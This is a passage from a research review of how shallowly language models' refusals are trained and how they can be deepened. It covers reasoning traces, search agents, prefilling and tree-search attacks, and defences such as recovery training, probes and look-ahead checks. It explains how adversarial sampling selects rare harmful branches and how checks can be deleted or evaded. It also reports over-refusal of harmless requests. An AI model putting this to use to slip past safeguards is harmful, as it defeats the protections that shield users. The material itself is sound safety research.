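Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled continuations from four open models on 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. Each model wrote five reasoning traces per request and five answers per trace, and an automated judge scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. When the trace determines the outcome, scores vary between traces but not within them. For example, if one trace always leads to a 0 and another always leads to a 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across both traces but 0 within each.

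Scores varied less within a trace than across traces in all four models. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a trace was 0.003, partly because the model refused many requests every time. A search that branches only after the reasoning ends would therefore rarely change whether this model refuses.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in the trace the outcome is settled. They picked 32 requests for which different traces led to different outcomes, cut each trace after every sentence, and sampled ten continuations from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation in outcomes fell sharply over the first few sentences, and often after the first one. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. The same two sentences led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B,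 which was also trained on outputs from the larger DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation fell gradually along the trace.

The best search depends on how early the outcome is settled. If the first sentence settles it, a search does best to sample many first sentences. If the outcome stays open for longer, as in GPT-OSS-20B, a scorer has more chances to influence it in either direction.

GPT-OSS-20B provides better evidence of where safety training acts than the distilled DeepSeek models do, because its developers trained it to reason about safety policies in its trace. No safety-specific training is documented for the DeepSeek models, which may have copied refusals from their teacher. But the gradual pattern comes from one model on 32 requests, chosen because the outcome varied between traces, so it does not cover requests that the model always refuses.

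### A drop at the end of the reasoning

Evidence from inside the network seems to place the decision much later. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict from a model's internal state whether it would refuse, then applied the probe at every token of the reasoning trace. In reasoning models with weak safety behavior, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed at a level similar to that of safer models, and dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, which are mostly the fixed markers that close the reasoning. Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

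Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off about 3% of the heads brought attack success rates below 10%. This intervention is stronger evidence than the probe alone because it changed the models' behavior.

The probe may have learned to recognize harmful topics rather than an intention to refuse, because its refusal examples came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations. If so, a high reading in the middle of a trace would mean that the model still represents the request as harmful, similar to what the probes in *Any-Depth Alignment* detected in ordinary answers.

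This reading would also reconcile the two studies, which both include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. An opening sentence can make compliance nearly certain while the model still represents the request as harmful. The heads at the end of the trace would then produce an outcome that the earlier text had already made likely. If the model intended to refuse until the last few tokens, resampling from the middle of a compliant trace should produce many refusals, but it rarely did on the requests that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected.

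### Deciding before the reasoning starts

Reasoning can itself weaken refusals. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three DeepSeek-R1 models with reasoning switched on and off. The models were much safer with it off. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from generating the reasoning.

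Other results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason about images as well as text. Two methods that cut out or shorten the reasoning only lowered the average attack success rate from 44.0% to about 31%. Most of the weakness remained without the full reasoning trace, so reasoning training had probably also changed how the models answer directly.

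Chen and colleagues trained models to decide whether to refuse a request before reasoning about it. They first recorded the refusals of a safer model, such as the same model with its reasoning turned off, and trained a small classifier to predict them. They then trained the reasoning model to encode the same prediction in its internal state, averaged over the request's tokens before any reasoning. The model also learned to refuse harmful requests immediately and to reason only about the others.

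Across six models, the attack success rate fell from 26–67% to 3–7% on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and from 51–64% to 14–25% on WildJailbreak, whose requests disguise their purpose. Without the training of the internal state, one model still failed on 53.6% of the WildJailbreak requests, compared with 18.8% with it.

Like ordinary safety training, this training concentrates the decision at a single early point. It works well when the model receives a request in the normal way. But the attacks in these tests changed the request and let the model write its own reasoning, so the results do not show how the trained models would continue a trace that had already begun to comply. If the training had little effect on later reasoning, a search that got past the early decision would face little further resistance.

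### Correcting the first few steps

SafeThink, a method from Ghosal and colleagues, corrects reasoning as it is generated, without retraining the model. A safety classifier scores each step of the reasoning trace. If a step scores below a threshold, the program rejects it, inserts a short reminder to think safely and samples the step again.

| Model and test | Attack success before | With SafeThink |
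|---|---|---|
| LlamaV-o1, JailbreakV-28K | 63.33% | 5.74% |
| R1-Onevision, Hades | 69.07% | 5.65% |

The method barely affected ordinary reasoning. Accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, went from 65.20% to 65.00%.

Allowing corrections only in the first one to three steps was usually enough to make the whole output safe. This fits the finding that early sentences can determine the outcome. The experiment varied how long corrections continued but always started them at the first step, so it doesn't show that corrections started later would fail.

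A second experiment sampled up to 20 possible next steps from a partial trace under attack and kept the one with the highest safety score. In three models, even the best of 20 scored below the threshold on average. With the reminder, two samples were enough to pass the threshold.

The proposer set a hard limit on this search because it rarely generated safe steps. If 20 samples contain a safe step less than half the time, each sample has less than a 3.4% chance of being safe. Saffron-1 found many safe continuations ten tokens into a harmful answer, but with a different model and a much wider search. When safe steps are this rare, someone searching for harmful output can use nearly any continuation and gains little from selecting among them. However, the models in this experiment had lost much of their safety behavior in reasoning training, so the experiment does not show that safe continuations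 of partial traces are equally rare in well-trained models.

### Recovering from unsafe reasoning

A model can notice that a request is harmful and still reason its way toward compliance. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and report that it can appear after training on harmless reasoning tasks. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a model trained with Self-ReSET, which teaches recovery. The model called a request concerning, then reasoned that the user might be a student and began to lean toward helping, before it reconsidered and refused.

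Self-ReSET uses 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests. As the model writes traces, the guard checks them for unsafe states. When it finds one, the program cuts the trace at the first flagged token and stores the partial trace. The store holds 256 partial traces and drops the oldest as new ones arrive, so it reflects the model's current mistakes. The model then writes 16 continuations from a stored trace. For a harmful request, a continuation earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is safe and 0 otherwise.

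Each continuation's weight in the update depends on how it compares with the rest of its group:

weight = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 continuations are safe, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so safe continuations get a weight of about +1.7 and unsafe ones about −0.6. If all 16 are unsafe, there is nothing to compare and the program discards the group. One reason to cut traces early is that this happens less often. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave a safe answer after 13.7% of 50-token openings of unsafe traces, but after only 8.4% of whole unsafe traces. If every trace had the average rate, a group of 16 would include at least one safe continuation 91% of the time with 50-token openings and 75% of the time with whole traces.

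Zhang and colleagues compared Self-ReSET with plain reinforcement learning and with RECAP. Plain reinforcement learning uses the same reward as Self-ReSET but always starts from the request. RECAP, a method by Peng and colleagues, starts some of the training from flawed traces prepared in advance. Its code was not public, so Zhang and colleagues built their own version with 500-token traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows how often each model gave a safe answer after the first 50 tokens of an unsafe trace and after the whole trace.

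| Model | Before training | Plain reinforcement learning | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 13.7% → 8.4% | 31.3% → 11.5% | 38.9% → 14.5% | 74.8% → 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.9% → 13.0% | 52.8% → 22.0% | 72.4% → 40.7% | 82.1% → 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.5% → 2.8% | 56.6% → 40.6% | 60.4% → 40.6% | 87.7% → 81.1% |

Before training, the models recovered almost as rarely when supplied with the first 50 tokens of the trace as when supplied with all of it. Those 50 tokens may already have determined the outcome, or the models may nearly always have failed on these requests anyway. A test with no tokens supplied would distinguish the two explanations, but the table in *Self-ReSET* starts at 50.

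The comparison with plain reinforcement learning is also evidence about why safety training is shallow. Both methods reward only the final answer and differ mainly in where the model starts. Qi and colleagues suggested that training stays shallow because models rarely visit the middle of a harmful output. If so, starting there should help, and it did. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary answers, where harmful text already written counts against the answer. After an unsafe trace, the model can still earn the reward by giving an entirely safe final answer.

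Zhang and colleagues argue that traces prepared in advance transfer less well because they cover only a narrow range of mistakes and differ from what the model writes itself. The model's typical mistakes also change during training, while the prepared traces stay the same. The results only partly support this. RECAP's traces came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so that model should have benefited most. Yet after a whole unsafe trace, RECAP beat plain reinforcement learning by only 3 percentage points on that model, compared with 19 on the Llama model and none on Qwen3-8B.

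Perhaps the traces carried over to the Llama model because both DeepSeek models were trained to imitate the same teacher, while Qwen3-8B learned from a different one. RECAP's traces were also longer than many traces cut off early would be, and they stayed the same throughout training. An experiment that changed only the source of the traces would show how much the source matters.

Self-ReSET also helped when the models received disguised requests in the normal way. On WildJailbreak, the share of safe answers rose from 48.1% to 91.3% for the Qwen-based DeepSeek model and from 56.0% to 95.1% for Qwen3-8B. It helped much less against H-CoT, an attack that makes harmful reasoning look harmless. With Self-ReSET, the two DeepSeek models gave safe answers to H-CoT only 23.5% and 37% of the time, compared with 2.0% and 10.5% with RECAP.

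### Agents that search the web

An agent can take a harmful action before refusing the request in its answer. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions using a search engine. They rewarded correct answers in the right format, not safety.

The trained agents refused harmful requests given in the normal way about as strongly as the original chat models did. The Qwen agents often turned a harmful request into a harmless query, such as one about the legal consequences of a crime. The Llama agent did this less reliably, issuing harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it searched the web.

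The researchers then made the models search before they could refuse. The original models often searched safely and stopped, while the trained agents tended to follow one unsafe query with several more. The trained agents' average query safety score fell by as much as 69.6%, and they scored below the original models on each of the first five queries. Some agents issued harmful queries even when the supplied text contained a refusal just before the search.

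These experiments followed one path for each request, always choosing the most probable token. They show that forcing an early search makes later actions less safe, but they don't show that the first unsafe query causes the next one. Both queries could result from the same request and the same weakened training. To test this, researchers could replace only the first query with a safe one and see whether the later queries become safer.

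Yang and colleagues attribute the change to the reward, which favors queries that closely match the question. They found that training had moved the models' internal states along a direction associated with harmful queries. Penalizing movement in that direction restored the original level of safety with little loss of accuracy, even though all the training questions were harmless.

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared search agents with the chat models they run on. The table shows the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT.

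| Chat model | Without search | As a search agent | After training for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.3% | 52.7% | 63.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.3% | 27.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 8.8% | 7.9% | Not trained |
| Mistral-NeMo-8B | 1.9% | 11.2% | Not trained |

Turning four chat models into agents made three of them more harmful and had almost no effect on the largest. On another set of jailbreak requests, all four did badly, and search made little difference.

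On the plainer requests, harmful answers were most common when an agent had issued an unsafe query and least common when it had not searched at all. But blocking unsafe queries in the trained 7B agent only lowered the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 36.3% to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents only lowered it to 35.2%. The retrieved documents therefore seem to explain little of the harm. An unsafe query may instead be a sign that the model is already on its way to complying.

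Zhan and colleagues then trained agents with rewards for correct answers, safe and helpful responses, and safe queries. The 7B model's rate of harmful answers fell to 3.3%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. Without the reward for safe queries, the rate of harmful answers was 9.5%.

Much of this improvement came from searching less. On StrongREJECT, the agent trained only for accuracy searched in 68.6% of cases and the safer agent in 4.9%. A simpler reward based only on whether the final response was safe reduced harmful answers further, to 2.7%, but the responses were less helpful and the agent searched in 1.4% of cases. The low search rates show that the agents learned to avoid an early step that often preceded harm, but not how an agent would behave if a search algorithm selected a branch in which the agent had already searched, as in the forced searches that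 Yang and colleagues tested.

### Tree search over agent actions

In *COMPASS*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used Monte Carlo tree search to find risky points in an agent's behavior and then trained the agent on them. At each node, the agent could issue a query, extract evidence from the results or answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed these actions, and a second language model scored how far each path had progressed toward a harmful answer. The tree search in *STAIR* had the opposite aim and rewarded safe answers.

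Shen and colleagues searched each successful path for the first action above a risk threshold. They also kept some later actions and the harmful answer, and some suspicious steps from paths that had ended safely. The model wrote a safer replacement for each one, and DPO trained the model to prefer the replacement from that point on.

The Qwen agent's rate of harmful answers, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, fell from 52.1% to 18.0%. The same training data reduced the rate for a Llama-3.1-8B agent from 27.3% to 14.6%, although Qwen had generated the original paths. Correcting only the final answers worked less well than also correcting the intermediate steps. This suggests that an agent's intermediate steps provide useful training signals, as the recovery results suggest for reasoning traces.

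Shen and colleagues also compared their tree search with unguided sampling of whole paths, and with a tree search that didn't score unfinished paths. Models trained on paths from the guided search were safer, and the search cost less to run. Of the agent studies here, this one comes closest to directly comparing sampling many paths with selecting among branches. But it measures how useful the paths were as training data, not how often each method found a harmful answer.

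The search task may also have been easy. Its harmful requests came from WildTeaming, a collection of jailbreak requests, and the same Qwen model gave harmful answers to 87.2% of a test sample from that collection without any search. A tree search could therefore find many harmful paths without getting past many refusals. A stronger test would use requests that the agent almost always refuses, give both methods the same number of model calls, and compare how often each reaches a harmful action.

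## Training and checks that act throughout an answer

Developers can make a model safer in the middle of an answer by training it to be likely to refuse at that point, or by running a check that stops a harmful answer partway. The training also changes which continuations the model generates in a search. Most tests of either approach sample only one continuation of each harmful answer. A search samples many and keeps the ones that score highest, so a method that works 95% of the time on a single try may still fail often there.

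### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues built each recovery example from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They cut the harmful answer after k tokens and trained the model to write the refusal from there. Ordinary safety data doesn't contain text like this, which breaks off a set of instructions and goes straight into "I cannot fulfill your request".

Training minimizes

0.2 × average of [ −log p(r | x, first k tokens of h) ] + 0.8 × average of [ −log p(y′ | x′) ]

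The first term makes the refusal likely after the cut. The second preserves ordinary behavior by training on the original model's answer, y′, to a harmless instruction, x′. Half the time k is 0, which gives a plain refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. With 256 harmful requests, each depth gets only about one example per pass through the data, so the model has to learn to break off at any depth.

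The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model became only slightly less useful. Its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5% on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

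Qi and colleagues also repeated their test that samples many answers under different settings and keeps the most harmful one. The attack's success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI and from 84.3% to 1.0% on the second set of requests. This is their closest test to a search, but every sample started from the beginning of the answer. Half of the safety examples were plain refusals, so part of the improvement may come from stronger refusals at the start of the answer.

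The 4.5% rate is a poor guide to how often a search would succeed after keeping a harmful opening, because the search would sample many continuations of it. If every request had a 4.5% chance of a harmful continuation, 20 independent continuations would include at least one harmful one 60% of the time. If the model instead always continued harmfully on about 15 of the 330 requests and never on the others, 20 continuations would still yield a harmful one for only 4.5% of requests. Sampling each request many times from the same harmful opening would show which case is closer to what happens.

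### How far the training carries

The recovery examples stopped at 100 tokens, and *Any-Depth Alignment* tested models trained on them at greater depths. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the recovery-trained version of Gemma-2-9B refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The ordinary version almost never refused, so the training had some effect well beyond the depths it covered. The paper reports a lower average, about 40%, across recovery-trained models.

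The model's new tendency to refuse partway through an answer was also easy to remove. After 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions, its refusal rate 100 tokens into an answer fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that their recovery-trained model lost less of its safety than the original did when fine-tuned on harmless data. Both findings could be right if fine-tuning mostly preserves refusals at the start of an answer but removes later ones.

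A search can also produce harmful text in places that the recovery examples did not cover. Those examples always put harmful text at the start of the answer, and Lyu and colleagues found that the trained models recovered less well when that text came after part of a refusal.

### Training on the worst position

To fix this weakness, Lyu and colleagues added a small search to training. For each request, they take the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer and insert them at each of 32 random points in a refusal, which gives 32 partial answers. They score these with the margin described earlier and train the model to write the full refusal from the one with the highest margin, where the model is most likely to continue the harmful answer. The worst position can change as the model improves, and the search then selects the new one.

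The table compares this method with recovery examples on three models. Each range gives the lowest and highest attack success rates with 25 to 100 harmful tokens supplied.

| Model | Training | After part of a refusal | At the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Recovery examples | 18.4–34.3% | 3.8–20.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Worst position | 2.7–5.9% | 6.5–21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Recovery examples | 18.3–35.3% | 1.3–29.0% |
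| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Worst position | 1.9–10.4% | 1.6–23.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Recovery examples | 13.2–24.8% | 7.1–22.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Worst position | 0.3–6.6% | 13.8–29.2% |

The gain is large when the harmful text is inside a refusal. When the harmful text is at the start, the method does about as well as recovery examples on Llama 2, somewhat better on Llama 3.1 with longer passages, and worse on Gemma. Each method works best on the kind of text used in its training, so neither seems to have taught the models to recover from harmful text wherever it appears.

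Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if none of a list of refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens. This test counts a vague or useless continuation as harmful and a refusal followed by harmful text as safe. They included harmless instructions in the training to preserve usefulness but reported no usefulness scores after training.

The training uses the worst of 32 positions for the harmful text. This lowers the chance of a harmful continuation at the weakest position, which should help against a search. But a search selects among possible continuations, and the training doesn't target the rare ones it would keep. At the lowest success rate for Llama 2, 2.7%, 20 independent continuations would still include at least one success 42% of the time if every request were equally vulnerable.

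A related approach disturbs the model's internal state instead of its text. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues randomly suppress the internal signal for refusal during training, so the model must learn to rebuild it. The latent adversarial training described earlier, which held up well against guided search, also disturbs internal states.

### Likely refusals and high-ranked alternatives

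*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, found that a model trained on recovery examples can be very likely to refuse while still ranking harmful continuations high among the alternatives. A test that samples one answer in the usual way would mostly get refusals.

The paper's remedy, PRESTO, adds a training term that limits the model's attention to harmful tokens already in its answer. Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the prediction of the next one. The aim is to make the whole ranking of next tokens match the ranking implied by the recovery examples, so that harmful options move down the list as well as becoming less probable.

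This probably works because it is mainly the preceding harmful text that makes a harmful next token likely. If the model relies less on that text, its prediction should depend more on the request, and models are good at refusing harmful requests.

PRESTO improved the average score on StrongREJECT by a factor of up to 4.7 in tests on three open models. This ratio does not show how much harm remains, since a fall from 0.47 to 0.10 and a fall from 0.047 to 0.010 are both 4.7-fold improvements. The test is relevant to search because it covers more than the model's most probable choice, and a method that lowers the rank of harmful options should also make them rarer among a search's candidates.

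### A penalty for failing to recover

Young argues that ordinary training gives no signal past the harm horizon, and proposes adding one. The method starts with a list of recovery tokens, such as "I" or "Sorry", that suggest the model is turning back. Training then minimizes

λ × average harm + KL(trained model, base model) + μ × sum over t of γ^(t−1) × average chance of no recovery token at t

μ sets the strength of the new penalty, and γ, which is at most 1, can make it weaker at later positions. The last average runs over a chosen set of harmful prefixes instead of the model's own answers. The penalty therefore applies in the middle of harmful answers even if the model would never write them itself.

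Past the harm horizon, the best solution has a simple form. The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p / (1 − p)], and the penalty adds a fixed amount to them:

log-odds of recovery (trained) = log-odds of recovery (base) + μγ^(t−1)

In the earlier example, a base model has a 0.01% chance of breaking off at each token. Adding 5.3 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 200 and raises the chance to 2%. Adding 9.2 raises it to 50%. If γ is 0.99, a penalty that adds 5.3 at the first token adds only about 2 at the hundredth, so the chance of breaking off there is 0.07%.

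According to the formula, the best solution multiplies the probability of every recovery token by one factor and that of every other token by another, so the other tokens keep their relative probabilities when the model does not recover. Suppose that after some harmful prefix the base model gives 60% to one harmful continuation, 30% to another and 10% to recovery. Adding 5 to the log-odds of recovery raises its probability to 94.3% and lowers the other two to 3.8% and 1.9%, so the first harmful continuation is still twice as likely as the second.

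A search that discarded every recovery at this point would therefore choose among the same continuations, in the same proportions, as with the base model, but it would need about 16 times as many samples. This may also help explain the finding about ranks, because training that only promotes refusals is unlikely to reorder the alternatives much.

### A probability of recovery is not a guarantee against selection

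Young proves a result about the worst case. If the base model gives recovery at least some minimum probability after nearly every prefix in the chosen set, the trained model gives it at least a certain higher probability. The paper calls this a robustness guarantee, but what it guarantees is a probability for each draw. If a continuation recovers with probability r, the chance that at least one of n independent continuations does not is

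1 − rⁿ

| Chance that one continuation recovers | 1 continuation | 20 continuations | 100 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 88% | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% |

A model that recovers 99% of the time would look very safe in a prefilling test, but it would more likely than not fail at least once in 100 samples. Recovering repeatedly later in the answer helps, as the earlier calculations with several barriers showed, but only if getting past each barrier usually takes many more samples than a search can draw there.

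High barriers are achievable in theory. Going from 99% to 99.99% requires raising the log-odds by another 4.6, about as much as going from 50% to 99%. But the theorem assumes that training can adjust each position freely, and real models may not have the capacity to learn recovery from every harmful prefix. Young acknowledges that the required penalty may also be too large to be practical where the base model almost never recovers.

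The result also depends on the list of tokens and the set of prefixes. "I" can begin "I cannot", but it can also begin "I will now explain", so a model can give a recovery token a high probability without being likely to refuse. A search may also produce text unlike any prefix in the set. Self-ReSET, described in the previous section, reduces this problem for reasoning models by training on partial traces that the model wrote itself. Young reports no experiments with the penalty.

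### Two checks that use the model's own judgment

*Any-Depth Alignment* leaves the model's weights unchanged. Inserting the assistant header (the tokens that open the model's turn) partway through a harmful answer often makes the model refuse. The paper uses this effect in two checks that run at regular intervals as the model writes.

The look-ahead pauses the answer, for example every 100 tokens, and copies the text so far. The program inserts the header into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If they contain a refusal, the program returns the refusal and stops. Otherwise, it throws the copy away and the original answer continues from where it paused.

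The other check uses the linear probe described earlier. The program again inserts the header into a copy, but the model writes nothing after it. Instead, the probe classifies the answer using the model's internal state at one of the header tokens. If the probe labels the answer harmful, the program stops the answer.

The table compares these checks with other methods on Gemma-2-9B. The middle column shows how often each method caught a harmful answer after 500 tokens, as a range across four benchmarks. The last two columns show false refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, and on whichever of seven ordinary benchmarks had the most.

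| Method | Harmful answers caught | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, worst ordinary benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Asking the model if its answer is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| Separate classifier (Llama Guard 4) | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Look-ahead | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Linear probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

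The false refusal rates on XSTest are not fully comparable. The ordinary Gemma model refuses 14.0% of these requests by itself, while the figures for the checks appear to count only the answers that a check flagged. Adding the probe would not bring the model's total refusal rate down to 0.4%.

The look-ahead works best on models that already refuse well. For Claude Sonnet 4, it restored refusals in more than 95% of cases at 500 tokens. The probe's success rate stayed close to 100% on every open model tested, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, although its training data only went up to 500. The probe also held up much better after fine-tuning than recovery training did. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, it still caught more than 99% of harmful answers at a depth of 100 tokens.

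Some of this accuracy may come from writing style. According to the paper's appendix, a GPT model that the researchers had made misaligned wrote both the harmful training examples and the harmful answers in the prefilling tests, so a probe could do well on those tests by recognizing that model's prose. The results on altered requests count against this explanation, because the tested model wrote its own answers there. On Gemma-2-9B, the probe cut the average success rate of four attacks that alter the request from more than 50% to 2%.

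The probe also needs little time and memory. For models with 8 billion parameters, one check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of extra memory, however long the answer is. A separate classifier has to read the whole text, which takes nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a 10,000-token answer. Running the probe every 100 tokens on a 3,500-token answer would add just under a second in total. The look-ahead needs more computation, since 20 extra tokens for every 100 increase the generated text by up to a fifth.

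Neither check has been tested against a search. In the prefilling tests, the probe for Gemma missed at most 0.3% of harmful answers on any benchmark. If each harmful branch independently had a 0.3% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one in 60 would be about 17%. Repeating the check as each branch grows should lower this chance unless the same branches are missed every time, which may well happen if their wording hides the harm.

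With a check every 100 tokens, the model can write up to 100 tokens of harmful text before the program stops it. The paper notes that a few harmful tokens may reach the user. In a search, that text might also reach the scorer unless the program checks each branch before scoring it. For agents, the paper suggests, but does not test, running the check just before an action takes effect, which would be the natural place for it in a tree of actions.

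### Making the early decision explicit

Ma and colleagues take the opposite approach in *SHALLOWDEFEND*. They argue that if a few early tokens largely determine the rest of an answer, developers should use those tokens deliberately, so their models write an assessment and a decision before each reply. The method targets long conversations in which a user works toward a harmful request through a series of innocent-looking messages. By the last message, an ordinary model may tend to start its reply by complying.

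Training uses reinforcement learning on whole conversations and rewards only the last turn. One version uses the rule described earlier, which rewards a correct decision followed by some reply. This rule needs no judge, because the researchers know in advance whether each conversation is harmful. It requires a reply because the model could otherwise learn to write "refuse" and stop. The other version uses a classifier to judge the reply and allows a third decision, to redirect the user to something safe.

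| Model | Version | Safe replies | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | New format only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Trained with the rule | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | New format only | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
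| Qwen3-8B | Trained with the rule | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

The rates of safe replies are averages over five sets of multi-turn attacks. Training produced most of the gain on Llama, but on Qwen the new format alone produced slightly more than half of the gain. Writing a decision mattered more than assessing the request. When Ma and colleagues trained a Llama model to assess the request without writing a decision, it was less safe against human-written attacks than the original model.

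They describe the cost as somewhat higher over-refusal, which understates it. XSB, like XSTest, contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, and both trained models refused more than half of those in XSB. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, but those tests bypass the chat format, so they also bypass the assessment and decision.

In a test directly relevant to search, Ma and colleagues also sampled 12 answers to each of 104 harmful requests under varied settings and recorded how often the decision changed. When the Llama model used the format without training, a few samples switched to "comply", and about two thirds of those contained harmful answers. The trained models switched to "comply" at most 0.2% of the time.

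They conclude that training stops repeated sampling from producing harmful answers, but 1,248 samples per model are too few to establish that. Even if none had switched, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.24%. At that rate, 300 samples would include at least one "comply" about half the time. The requests were also plain, single messages that chat models easily refuse. Even without the training, at most 9% of requests produced a harmful answer in at least one of their 12 samples.

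The method thus makes the initial decision to refuse very hard to get past, but how safe a model stays beyond that point varies. When the researchers forced a decision to refuse and then supplied the start of a harmful reply, the trained Llama model stayed fairly safe after short passages and got steadily worse with longer ones. The trained Qwen model did only slightly better than the untrained one. Ma and colleagues don't count this as a failure because they assume that attackers control only the user's messages. A search that keeps rare branches could get past the decision without anyone supplying text, but it would first have to find a branch that does so.

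### Making branches rare and closing them

All the training methods here change the proposer's probabilities, so they act as soft limits on a search. A model that refuses 95% of the time after some partial answer still continues the other 5% of the time, and a program can return to the same partial answer and sample again. A check can impose a hard limit because the probe, if it flags a partial answer, will flag the same text every time. The program can then close that branch and all its continuations.

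This holds only if the search cannot override the check. If the program treats a flag as just a low score, a high score for completing the task could outweigh it. A look-ahead that samples its 20 tokens at random can also give a different result on a second try, so the check is not a hard limit if the program can retry it until it passes.

Training and checks also fail in different ways. A trained model's failure to recover is partly due to chance, so the next sample may well be a refusal. But if a probe misses one piece of harmful text, it may miss everything written in a similar way. A search whose scorer happens to favor that kind of text could then fill its tree with branches the probe misses.

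A company that serves a model from its own computers can require every branch to pass a check, but *Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges that someone running an open-weight model can delete the check. Deleting it doesn't undo training, which is stored in the weights, although the same paper found that a short round of fine-tuning removed most of the effect of recovery examples.

Using both the training and a check should help. Suppose 5% of continuations are harmful after training and a check misses 5% of those. If the failures are independent, 0.25% of continuations are harmful and pass the check. The chance that 60 samples include at least one of these is 14%, compared with 95% for either method alone. But the look-ahead and the probe both rely on the model's ability to recognize harm. On requests where that ability is weak, the model is less likely to recover and the check is less likely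 to catch the failure, so the benefit is probably smaller.
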